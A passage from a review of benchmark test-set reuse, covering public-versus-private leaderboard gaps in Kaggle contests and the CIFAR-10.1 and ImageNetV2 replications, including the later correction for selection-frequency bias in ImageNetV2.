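Small p-values have other possible causes, however. The calculation assumes a separate random split for each submission, but a real contest uses one split for everyone. If a thousand entrants submit near-copies of one model and the split happens to favour it, all thousand get small p-values. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that this happened often, because many entrants build their models with the same standard software. The test also counts gaps in either direction, so the speech contest produces small p-values even though its best entries did better on the private items. Nor does the test correct for selecting the top 10% by public score.

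With hundreds of thousands of test items, a trivial gap can also produce a small p-value. In a contest the size of Allstate's, a gap of half a percentage point gives a p-value of about 0.04.

One reviewer of Roelofs and colleagues' paper proposed a sharper conclusion, that there was strong evidence of overfitting but that its extent was mild. The results support the claim that any overfitting was mild. The claim of strong evidence is less secure, because it relies on a test that near-identical entries can fail together by bad luck. A few contests had p-values close to the pattern expected without overfitting, and because the test is so easy to fail, they are probably free of it.

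### The five outliers among the accuracy contests

Roelofs and colleagues also averaged public minus private accuracy over all submissions in each contest. Most averages lay between −2 and +2 points and were spread about evenly around zero, as chance would produce. In five contests, public accuracy exceeded private accuracy by a larger margin. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the gap that chance alone would produce for one submission with 80% accuracy, assuming independent items and a random split.

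| Contest | Submissions | Public items | Private items | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU Robot Surface Detection | 1,574 | 852 | 853 | 1.9 points |
| DecMeg2014, decoding the human brain | 4,507 | 1,745 | 2,313 | 1.3 points |
| PadhAI, text or non-text images | 1,185 | 90 | 210 | 5.0 points |
| KaKR machine learning month | 3,307 | 209 | 209 | 3.9 points |
| Review sentiment (Light) | 3,528 | 400 | 100 | 4.5 points |

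The robot contest, in which entrants had to identify a floor surface from a robot's motion sensors, had the largest gap. The floor sloped in some places, which made the robot's orientation an unintended clue to the surface. To limit this, the organisers cut the recordings into short pieces and assigned separate pieces to the public and private parts. The two parts were then no longer random samples of the same data, so the gap is not evidence of overfitting.

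The brain-decoding contest had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Recordings from one person resemble each other, so the effective sample size is much closer to seven than to 4,000, and the table's estimate of chance variation is far too low. The organisers also divided the data by person. The sizes of the two parts are consistent with three people in the public part and four in the private part.

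Another reviewer objected to setting such a contest aside. A useful brain decoder has to work on people it has never seen, so splitting the data by person is a better test than splitting it randomly, which would make the models look better than they are. In this reviewer's experience, adaptive overfitting is worst when data are nearly i.i.d. The paper does not examine that case, which is common in practice.

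The PadhAI contest had 90 public items, so each item was worth more than a percentage point on the leaderboard. Chance alone could produce a gap of several points for one submission. Similar models tend to get the same items wrong, so averaging over 1,185 submissions removes less of this noise than it would if their errors were independent. The same applies to the KaKR contest, with 209 items in each part, and to the sentiment contest, where the private part had 100 items and the private score is noisier than the public one.

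Chance should make public scores too low as often as too high. They were too high in all three of these small contests, which would happen one time in eight if both directions were equally likely, so this is weak evidence of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues point out that in the outlier contests the gap shrinks among the very best submissions, where adaptation should have inflated public scores the most. But they discount very small test sets partly because entrants can more easily work out which items are public and then overfit to them. If so, some of the gap in these contests may be due to overfitting.

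### A minimum of 10,000 items?

Roelofs and colleagues plotted these average gaps against test set size for the 32 accuracy contests whose sizes were available. Based on the plot, they suggest 10,000 examples, public and private combined, as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. They add that a reliable recommendation would need broader investigation.

Nineteen of those contests had 10,000 items or more, and none of them was an outlier. Thirteen had fewer, assuming the voting contest had 696 items in each part, and five of them were outliers. The other eight showed no large average gap. These included a second sentiment contest, with 50 public items, 50 private items and 1,770 submissions, and a contest on telecoms customers in Nigeria, with 180 public and 420 private items. Kaggle's CIFAR-10 image contest, which just met the 10,000 minimum, was not an outlier even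 though only 300 of its items were public and it received 1,634 submissions.

These figures are good evidence that ordinary entrants cause little overfitting to a large test set, but they do not establish that a small one is unsafe. An average over all submissions gives much of its weight to weak and early entries. In a contest with 100 items, it also cannot distinguish adaptation from chance or from a slightly uneven split between public and private items. Distinguishing them would require the individual predictions or a fresh batch of test items.

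Individual contests with few test cases give mixed evidence. *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* describes one in which the leading team had a perfect public AUC of 1.0 but finished last with a private AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. *Crowdsourcing the creation of image segmentation algorithms for connectomics* reports no overfitting in a contest with 30 test images, of which the leaderboard used 10. But dividing an image into regions requires many more decisions than giving it a single label.

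*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that in a recent contest for AI agents, the average planning score fell from 54.0 on the public leaderboard to 42.7 on the private one. On the execution track, the public leader dropped from 72.73 to 45.45, while two teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64. These team scores are all multiples of 100/11, which suggests that each was based on about eleven tasks. If so, the leader's drop was a difference of three tasks.

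### Outliers under the other metrics

For the other 86 contests, Meta Kaggle gives only total scores. An accuracy score is enough to recover the number of mistakes and calculate a p-value, but an AUC or log loss score is not, so Roelofs and colleagues could only judge the plots by eye. The results were similar, with most gaps centred on zero and a tail made up mainly of contests with known problems.

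| Metric | Contests | Outliers | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34 | 5 | Very small test sets, splits by person or recording |
| AUC | 40 | 6 | Splits by date or person, a known split, a stray second test set, extreme private cases |
| MAP@K | 17 | 3 | Entrants knew which items were public |
| Log loss | 15 | 1 | Two stages with different data |
| Multiclass log loss | 14 | 4 | Test sets released in stages, or one test set used for both rankings |

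In two of the 19 outliers, entrants are known to have extracted the public labels. One is the cervical cancer contest that Whitehill attacked through its log loss. The other is the 2017 Data Science Bowl, on detecting lung cancer in scans, whose public test set covered only 198 patients. *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* describes how one participant used the five-digit scores to identify every public label and shared the method, which several others then used to get perfect public scores. Two of the ten best models on the final test set had done worse than random guessing on the public test set.

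Roelofs and colleagues had a sound reason to discount both contests. Each used a separate test set for a second stage, so a gap between public and private scores could come from the change of data. They claim that substantial overfitting is unlikely in ordinary work, which does not include deliberate label extraction. But a host has to plan for both ordinary work and label extraction, and should not take the 120 contests as evidence that nobody attacks leaderboards.

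### What the comparison could miss

In most of these contests, entrants could download the private test items without their labels. They could still learn from these items, for example by treating a model's most confident predictions as correct and training on them. This can fit a model to the private items as well as the public ones, which raises both scores, so the difference between them does not show this overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and assume that any such effect was small compared with overfitting to the public part.

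The assumption is plausible, because unlabelled items give much weaker feedback than a score, but they did not test it. Kaggle has since introduced code competitions, which would help to test it. Banachewicz and Massaron explain in *The Kaggle Book* that entrants in these competitions submit a program, which Kaggle runs on test data it has held back. If seeing the test items had mattered much, the drop from private score to score on fresh data should be larger for models from the older contests than for models from code competitions.

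The study sampled popular contests, where many submissions give entrants more chances to overfit, so finding little overfitting there is reassuring. But popular contests may also have larger test sets and more careful hosts, which would reduce overfitting. A contest with 200 submissions and 100 test items would not have been in the sample. Almost all the large gaps occurred in what Kaggle calls in-class contests, and hardly any in featured contests, which mostly offer prize money. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that in-class contests may receive less quality control.

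The study did not analyze contests in which entrants predict a number, and Roelofs and colleagues leave open whether overfitting is worse there. The attacks that Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated, which used numerical predictions for a few dozen patients, are a reason to check. Roelofs and colleagues also ask whether other platforms, such as CodaLab and EvalAI, would give the same result.

#### Changes in rank

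Kaggle entrants worry more about "shake-up", the change in rankings when the private scores appear, than about the size of these gaps. Roelofs and colleagues left it out of their analysis because large changes in rank can occur without any overfitting. Suppose 100 teams have expected accuracies spread evenly between 80% and 81%, and the public and private parts of the test set have 10,000 items each. The sampling error in one score has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, equivalent to about 40 places. Real teams build similar models, so much of their sampling error is shared and they would move less than this, but the order would still change a good deal.

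Leading scores are often closer than that. *Classifier uncertainty* notes that accuracies on Kaggle sometimes differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so chance can decide who wins. *KohakuRAG* (2026) reports that the top 20 public teams in one contest changed order substantially on the private leaderboard, although the leaders generally remained competitive.

Leaving out ranks is reasonable for a study of overfitting, but it is a serious omission for a host about to award a prize, and one of the paper's reviewers asked for results on ranks. Roelofs and colleagues compared their findings by hand with an existing analysis of shake-up on Kaggle, and the results generally matched on which contests had problems.

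### Medical imaging: is the winner really better?

In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) compared evaluation noise with the winner gap in eight Kaggle contests, five on diagnosis and three on outlining structures in images. Evaluation noise is the spread of the differences between public and private scores. The winner gap is the lead of the best entry over the entry that only just makes the top 10%. If the noise exceeds the gap, the winner's lead is smaller than the variation to expect from changing the test sample.

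In five of the eight contests, including those on lung cancer, schizophrenia, prostate cancer and bleeding in the brain, the noise exceeded the winner gap. In a sixth, on collapsed lungs, scores fell from the public to the private set by more than the winner gap. Varoquaux and Cheplygina call this drop overfitting, although they accept that a systematic shift can also come from a difference between the two datasets. The winner gap exceeded the noise only in the contests on COVID-19 and on outlining nerves.

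This is consistent with the findings on the 120 contests, because the gaps between public and private scores in a contest can average zero and still vary enough to make the order of the leading entries arbitrary. The remedy is more test data, since a rule against overfitting would not make the scores less noisy. Varoquaux and Cheplygina ask for at least several hundred test samples in medical work, and ideally thousands. They also recommend holding out several separate datasets instead of part of a single dataset, because a random split doesn't test whether a model will work at another hospital.

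### A private check with 45 queries

*MS MARCO* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar comparison outside Kaggle, on a leaderboard for search systems. The leaderboard ranks systems on 5,793 public queries by mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the position of the first relevant document, averaged over the queries. Every entrant also had to run 45 queries that did not count towards the public score.

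Craswell and colleagues tested how stable the ranking was by resampling the queries with replacement 1,000 times and ranking the systems each time. On the public queries, the leading system came first in 91% of these trials and never fell below third. On the 45 private queries, its expected place was fourth by the same measure and third by another common one. When they replaced the leaderboard's relevance labels with more thorough ones from TREC, a long-running evaluation programme for search systems, it came fifth and sixth on the two measures.

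They doubt that overfitting explains the drop. The group behind the leading system had submitted only twice, while the most active groups had submitted 12, 11 and 7 times. The system also stayed in the top five of about forty under the leaderboard's own labels, and some of the systems that overtook it may have trained on earlier TREC labels.

A check on 45 private queries could expose a fraudulent winner, but it is too weak to detect a modest amount of overfitting. If queries in both sets vary equally, the sampling error on 45 is about 11 times as large as on 5,793. The 45 were also not a random sample of the same queries, because TREC's assessors choose queries that are neither too easy nor too hard.

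Craswell and colleagues also describe how groups can overfit together, even though each may submit no more than two runs a month. Groups share code and copy what has worked for others, so one group could get lucky among many slight variations on a common method, or combine methods that did well on the same queries. The same can happen on Kaggle, where entrants publish code during a contest, so the number of submissions to the whole contest measures reuse better than any one team's total.

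### Fifteen years of Kaggle

The 2019 study's data end before most of Kaggle's growth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) covers competitions up to June 2025. Bönisch and Losaria wrote it for a Kaggle hackathon and warn that it has not been peer reviewed. For each contest, they calculated the average absolute difference between participants' public and private scores as a percentage of the range of public scores. Outside a few exceptional contests, the overall average was about 5–10%.

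If public accuracies run from 50% to 90%, that is a typical difference of 2 to 4 points. This does not show more overfitting than the earlier result, because the two measures are not comparable. Absolute differences cannot cancel out, so chance alone makes their average positive, and a private score higher than the public one also counts as a discrepancy. The measure also depends on the range of public accuracies, so a single broken entry at 10% would double the range and halve the reported discrepancy, even if no other model changed. The review is therefore more useful for identifying unusual contests than for estimating overfitting.

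One of those was a contest to predict a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans. It had only about 310 samples, and the scores were almost indistinguishable from random guessing. In another, run by the trading firm Optiver, the public scores became nearly perfect during the contest, while the private scores, which were based on later stock prices, improved only slightly.

The M5 contest, on forecasting Walmart sales, is the most instructive case. Many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05, because this improved their public scores and sales had risen from May to June in each of the previous five years. Sales did not rise in June 2016. Some teams in the public top 100 fell far, and others that had avoided the multiplier climbed by 1,000 to 5,000 places. The teams had tuned their forecasts to the leaderboard, but the multiplier failed because the private scores covered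 a later month. With a random split, it would have helped on the private items too.

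## CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: new test sets built by the old recipe

Unlike Kaggle hosts, the creators of the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet did not hold back a private test sample. By 2018, researchers had been comparing models on the same test images for almost ten years. The nearest substitute for a private sample is to build a new test set from the original image source, following the original procedure, and score published models on it.

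In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new CIFAR-10 test set by the original recipe, and a year later Recht and colleagues did the same for ImageNet. Every model they tested lost accuracy on the new images, often ten points or more. Recht and colleagues nevertheless concluded that reuse of the old test sets was an unlikely cause, because the models that scored highest on the old images also scored highest on the new ones.

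### Rebuilding CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Developers train a model on 50,000 of them and test it on the other 10,000. The pictures come from Tiny Images, a set of 80 million that other researchers gathered by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Many search results did not match the noun, so CIFAR-10's creators paid students to pick out suitable pictures and then checked the students' choices.

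Tiny Images still held many unused pictures, so Recht and colleagues could draw on the same source. They first traced every CIFAR-10 picture to the keyword it came from. The mix of keywords matters because objects in the same class can look very different. The most common keyword for airplanes is "stealth bomber", for example, so a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. They kept the 25 most common keywords in each class, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10, and matched the original proportions.

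Two of the paper's authors took the roles of the students and the researchers. The first looked at the existing pictures for a keyword, then chose new ones from the unused pictures, about 9,000 in all. The second removed any that were unclear or broke the original labelling instructions. They also removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 pictures, because a model might get those right from memory. Nobody ran a classifier on the new pictures until the set was complete, so the choice could not depend on which pictures the models got right.

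The finished set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 pictures. For a model with 90% accuracy, that gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±1 point, and the researchers were interested only in drops well above that. A larger set might have been harder than the original, because the students may already have taken the clearest pictures for some keywords. For "alley cat", the first author had to go through every remaining picture.

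### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet contains photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and its creators found candidate images through sites such as the photo-hosting service Flickr. Most researchers both tune their models and report their results on its official validation set of 50,000 images, so that set serves as the test set in practice. Recht and colleagues therefore built a new version of the validation set.

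They collected candidate images from Flickr, using the same kinds of search query and only photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Like ImageNet's creators, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to sort the images. In each task, a worker saw the definition of a class and a grid of 48 images, and selected the images that contained the object. At least ten workers judged each image.

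An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it for its class. If eight of ten workers agree that a photograph shows a throne, its selection frequency is 0.8. A low value suggests that the image is confusing or its label is wrong. Recht and colleagues mixed original ImageNet images into the grids so they could estimate selection frequencies for both old and new images.

From the same pool of candidates they built three test sets, each with ten images for every class, or 10,000 in all:

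- MatchedFrequency has the same distribution of selection frequencies in each class as the original images.
- Threshold0.7 is a sample of images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7.
- TopImages contains the ten images in each class with the highest selection frequency.

They also checked each set by hand and removed images with wrong labels. The three sets together are called ImageNetV2, but the name often refers to MatchedFrequency alone, the only one meant to replicate the original.

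### The drops and the fitted lines

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.1 and by 11 to 14 points on MatchedFrequency. The table gives results for some of the models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Random features and Fisher vectors predate the neural networks in the rest of the table.

| Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Old rank → new rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
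| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 [98.1, 98.6] | 95.5 [94.5, 96.4] | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 [96.8, 97.4] | 93.0 [91.8, 94.1] | 4.1 | 6 → 5 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9 [95.5, 96.3] | 89.7 [88.3, 91.0] | 6.2 | 16 → 14 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 [93.0, 93.9] | 85.2 [83.5, 86.7] | 8.3 | 23 → 24 |
| VGG-15 | 93.0 [92.5, 93.5] | 84.9 [83.2, 86.4] | 8.1 | 27 → 27 |
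| Random features | 85.6 [84.9, 86.3] | 73.1 [71.1, 75.1] | 12.5 | 31 → 31 |
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| PNASNet | 82.9 [82.5, 83.2] | 72.2 [71.3, 73.1] | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 [82.2, 82.8] | 72.2 [71.3, 73.1] | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 [77.9, 78.7] | 67.0 [66.1, 67.9] | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 [73.8, 74.6] | 61.9 [60.9, 62.8] | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 [56.1, 57.0] | 44.0 [43.0, 45.0] | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
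| Fisher vectors | 35.1 [34.7, 35.5] | 24.1 [23.2, 24.9] | 11.0 | 65 → 65 |

These figures are for top-1 accuracy, which counts only a model's first guess. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the model's five best guesses, fell from 96% to 90% for the best ImageNet model. The winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition had reached 89%, so the drop equaled about five years of progress.

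On each benchmark, the new scores follow the old ones closely. Recht and colleagues fitted these lines, with both accuracies in per cent:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

VGG-15 scored 93.0% on the old CIFAR-10 test set and 84.9% on the new one, where the first line predicts 1.69 × 93.0 − 72.7 = 84.5%. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old ImageNet images and 67.0% on the new ones, where the second line predicts 66.7%.

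The slope shows how much of an improvement on the old images carried over to the new ones. A model one point better on the old CIFAR-10 images was on average 1.69 points better on the new ones (95% interval 1.63 to 1.76). On ImageNet the figure was 1.11 (interval 1.07 to 1.19). Some techniques helped far more on the new images than on the old ones. Cutout, which blanks out part of each training picture, raised one network's accuracy by 0.12 points on the old CIFAR-10 images and by about 1.5 points on the new ones.

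### The argument from slope and ranking

Because one model's drop cannot separate adaptation from a change in the images, Recht and colleagues looked at how the drop varied between models.

Researchers usually develop a new model by improving on earlier ones, and they check each change against the same test images. If this inflates scores, later models should have the most inflated scores, because they build on the most tuning. Later models also tend to be more accurate, so the most accurate models should lose the most on fresh images, which would make the slope less than 1. In an extreme case, accuracy on fresh images would have stopped improving years ago and the line would become flat. The ranking should change too, since models that ranked high by fitting the test images would fall.

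On CIFAR-10, PyramidNet with AutoAugment's lead over VGG-15 grew from 5.4 points on the old images to 10.6 on the new ones. If a quarter of the original lead had come from adaptation, and the new images had been equally hard, the lead would have shrunk to about 4 points. Leads on ImageNet grew only slightly, and the ranking barely changed on either benchmark. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped mainly because of the distribution gap, meaning that the new images were somewhat harder.

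#### Smaller drops near 100%

The slopes make the better models look more robust than they are. When images get harder, a model with 98% accuracy will usually lose fewer points than one with 85%, but the stronger model's error rate can grow by a larger factor. One Shake-Shake network's error rate tripled from 3.4% to 10.2% on CIFAR-10.1, while VGG-15's roughly doubled, from 7.0% to 15.1%. A slope above 1 is therefore partly what we would expect from harder images, and a fair test for adaptation has to allow for that.

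Recht and colleagues describe a simple model of difficulty that provides such a test, although they do not claim it is the true explanation. Suppose that each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and that the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

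Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

If every image becomes harder by the same amount, the expression in brackets falls by the same amount c for every classifier. The new accuracy is then

new = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old) − c).

With c set to 0.45 for CIFAR-10 and 0.34 for ImageNet to fit the published scores, this formula comes within about a percentage point of the observed accuracy for every model in the table above. It fits better than the straight lines do at the extremes.

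| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Straight line | Equal increase in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment (CIFAR-10) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 93.6% | 95.5% |
| ResNet-110 (CIFAR-10) | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| Random features (CIFAR-10) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| PNASNet (ImageNet) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% | 43.0% |
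| Fisher vectors (ImageNet) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 23.5% |

If later models were more adapted to the old images, they would need a larger c than earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, c lies between 0.42 and 0.47 for individual models, with no upward trend. This supports Recht and colleagues' conclusion, although the slope of 1.69 is now only weak evidence for it.

The ImageNet results are less clear. The two oldest methods in the table, Fisher vectors and AlexNet, have values of about 0.32, while the later models are between 0.34 and 0.36. If PNASNet had the same value as AlexNet, it would have scored about 1.5 points higher on the new images, which is a small part of an 11-point drop. Adaptation could explain this difference, but so could a slightly different spread of difficulty in the new set.

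#### Inflation that is the same for everyone

The argument can only detect adaptation that varies between models. If years of reuse had raised every model's score by five points, the ranking and the slope would be unchanged. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this, and think that ruling out such a uniform gain probably requires a new test set that is truly a random sample from the original distribution.

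Equal inflation probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Recht and colleagues wrote their own code for random features and Fisher vectors, so these versions had presumably not been through years of tuning by competing groups. They still lost 12.5 and 11.0 points. But this evidence is indirect, and it doesn't rule out an inflation of a point or two.

### Easier images restore the old scores

If the new images were harder, choosing easier ones should bring the scores back up. The other two versions of ImageNetV2 test this. All three versions come from the same Flickr candidates, and in each, more than 70% of the workers approved the average image.

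| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy | Average change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

On TopImages, the average model did slightly better than on the original images. The choice of rule changed top-1 accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and similar models. A data-cleaning detail that few readers would notice can therefore change measured accuracy as much as years of research.

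This shows that a distribution gap can be large enough to cause the whole drop, but not that it did. Choosing easier images raises scores, whatever caused the drop. Even if reuse had inflated the old scores by five points, some selection of easy images would have brought the new scores up to the old level.

Recht and colleagues looked for other causes. Retuning the models' settings for the new CIFAR-10 images recovered only about 0.6 points, and neither training on part of the new set nor cross-validation explained the drop. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the images hardest for the models in the new set as on those in the old set. The new images therefore seem harder for the models but not for people.

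The original ImageNet images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, and the MatchedFrequency images had 0.73. If selection frequency measures how easy an image is, the new set should have been slightly easier, yet accuracy fell by almost 12 points. Interpolating between Threshold0.7 and TopImages shows that new images would need an average frequency of about 0.90 for the models to classify them as accurately as the originals. Either the models had an advantage on the old images or the measured frequencies were misleading.

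### How noise made the new images harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the measured frequencies were misleading. With only about ten workers per image, a measured selection frequency is a noisy estimate of the true one, which is the share of all possible workers who would select the image. The errors average out to zero over all images, but not over images chosen for their measured frequency.

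Suppose every image is either clear or doubtful, and workers select a clear image 90% of the time and a doubtful one 50% of the time. The original test set has already been filtered, so 80% of its images are clear, compared with 20% in the unfiltered pool of new candidates. Ten workers judge every image, and the researchers want to replace the original images that got seven votes with new ones that also got seven.

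A clear image gets exactly seven votes with probability 0.057, and a doubtful one with probability 0.117. In 1,000 images from each source, we would therefore expect:

| Source | Clear images with 7 votes | Doubtful images with 7 votes | Share that are clear | Share of new workers who would select them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 46 | 23 | 66% | 76% |
| Candidate pool | 11 | 94 | 11% | 54% |

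Both groups have a measured frequency of 0.7, but the original group is mostly clear images that had bad luck, while the candidate group is mostly doubtful images that had good luck. If the researchers match the two sets this way at every number of votes, only 65% of the images in the new set will be clear, compared with 80% in the original. On average, new workers would select 76% of the new images and 82% of the original ones.

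The researchers cannot see this without fresh votes, because the votes they used for matching agree by construction. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to having a pile of fair coins and a pile of coins that always land heads. A few of the fair coins will land heads ten times in a row, and those ten flips will look the same as ten flips of a rigged coin.

Using more workers per image reduces the bias but does not remove it. Engstrom and colleagues work out a case in which the true frequencies follow beta distributions (a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1), with parameters α and β in the candidate pool and α + 1 and β in the original set. With n workers per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set follows the original set's distribution, and the rest follows the unfiltered pool's. For α = β = 2, that share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with 40.

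#### Measuring the frequencies again

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image in MatchedFrequency and in a sample of the original validation set. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the new images had scored 2 points higher in the earlier measurement.

Both averages were higher than in the first study, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and accepted only workers with a good record. The workers did not know which set an image came from, so these changes are unlikely to have favoured the old images. The bias also appears in Recht and colleagues' own data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise made the new set harder. When they matched on five workers' votes and checked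 the result with votes they had set aside, the matching votes overstated the average frequency by 2 to 3 points.

They then estimated how the models would have done if the new images had had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Simply reweighting the new images by their remeasured frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. This is still too high, because even 40 workers leave some noise. They corrected for the noise in two ways:

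- The jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, gave a drop of 4.6 points.
- A statistical model of the true frequencies and of the accuracy at each frequency gave 3.6 points, with a margin of ±1.5.

By the second estimate, the bias in the matching accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points.

#### What remains of the original conclusion

Most of the correction supports Recht and colleagues, who had said that the drop came mainly from harder images. Engstrom and colleagues identified a reason why the images were harder. The correction also limits how much reuse could have raised every ImageNet score equally. The limit was nearly 12 points before the correction and is now at most about 3.6, or 5 at the upper end of the margin, unless the new images were easier in some other way.

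The correction weakens the evidence from the slope, which falls from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09 for the same ImageNet models. The slope is no longer clearly above 1, so the data no longer support the claim that better models lose less on ImageNet. A slope of 0.92, the bottom of the range, would mean that 8% of each improvement failed to carry over to the new images. That is about 2 of the 26.4 points between AlexNet and PNASNet on the old images. The corrected data rule out large differences in adaptation between early and late models, but not small ones.

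Engstrom and colleagues did not try to divide the remaining 3.6 points between adaptation and the images, but they list further biases that could explain part of it. Some workers select more images than others regardless of what the images show, and the correction does not account for this. The original images had also passed two filters, one when ImageNet's creators built the dataset and another when Recht and colleagues measured selection frequencies again, while the new images had passed only the second. If workers' standards changed in between, the old images would be easier to recognise by both standards.

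The correction applies only to ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues did not use selection frequencies for CIFAR-10.1, and nobody has a comparable estimate of how much harder its images are. The evidence on CIFAR-10 still depends on the lack of any trend across models.

### Wrong labels in both test sets

More wrong labels in the new set than in the old one would also lower every model's score. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one class.

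They also estimated how many labels in ImageNetV2 are wrong. When two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, gave the same answer for an image, that answer differed from the label 11.15% of the time on ImageNetV2 and 4.74% of the time on ImageNet. From the difference, they inferred that at least 436 of the 10,000 images in ImageNetV2 have a wrong label, despite Recht and colleagues' review by hand.

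The two rates are not comparable, so they don't show that wrong labels explain part of the remaining drop. The ImageNet rate uses Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels, which accept any of several right answers, while the ImageNetV2 rate uses the labels as published. The 2019 study measured its models' old scores against the uncorrected labels, 12% of which were wrong. The estimate of 436 also assumes that the two models make the same number of joint mistakes on both sets. If ImageNetV2 is harder, they will make more on it, and some of the 436 labels may be right. Volkov and colleagues write that the structural problems carry over to ImageNetV2 at a similar rate, so there is little reason to attribute the drop to labels.

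Their results do suggest another advantage models could have on the old images. With the corrected labels, the accuracy of three general-purpose language models that accept images rose by 5 to 6 points, while that of EVA-02, the strongest of the models they group as supervised, rose by only 0.05 points. A likely reason is that a model trained on ImageNet's labels learns the dataset's labeling patterns, including some of its mistakes, and is marked correct for repeating them. A rebuilt test set with slightly different labeling patterns would reduce that advantage. The resulting drop in accuracy would be a distribution gap, because it comes from the training data and would occur even if nobody had ever looked at a test score.

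### Measuring inflation directly

A controlled experiment can measure inflation that does not show up in the slope. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned models on test data and recorded how much their scores rose.

They pooled all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and drew new training, validation and test samples from them for each run. Each time, they trained 30 versions of a model with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate and the random seed. They then compared the test scores of the version that did best on the test sample and the version that did best on the validation sample. The difference is what a researcher would gain by tuning on the test set. They did 30 runs for each of eight types of network.

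On CIFAR-10, the average gain was between 0.08 and 0.18 points, and the ranking of the eight networks did not change. The gain was zero in 48% of the runs, nearly always because the same version scored best on both samples. This nearly equal inflation is the kind that Recht and colleagues could not exclude, but it is tiny compared with drops of 3 to 15 points.

Gains were larger on smaller test sets. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, each test sample had about 500 examples, and gains ranged from 1.3 to 2.8 points. The ranking again stayed the same. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set does little harm to a comparison if everyone does it, and they encourage researchers to report it openly. But a 2-point gain would matter a lot if only one of two competing teams had tuned on the test set.

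They also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1. The versions tuned on the test sample did no better there than those tuned on the validation sample, apart from noise. We would expect this if the gain came only from fitting the test images, but 2,000 images are too few to reliably show a difference of a tenth of a point.

The experiment covers one search over 30 random settings. On real benchmarks, many groups test models over many years, and researchers use each score to help choose the next model. Fregonara and colleagues point out that their method captures neither effect. By a rough calculation, if a thousand independent models all had a true accuracy of 93%, the luckiest would score about 0.8 points too high on 10,000 images. For models at 78% on ImageNet's 50,000 images, the figure is 0.6 points. Choosing the best of many models therefore cannot by itself produce a drop of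 8 or 11 points. To overfit that much, researchers would have had to extract far more information from the scores, as the boosting attack does.

Scores on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet could still be inflated by a point or so. A rebuilt test set is a poor way to detect this because small differences in how people choose the images can change the scores by much more. To avoid this problem, Recht and colleagues recommend that creators of future benchmarks keep an extra test set from the original collection hidden for several years.

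## New test sets for digits, question answering and school arithmetic

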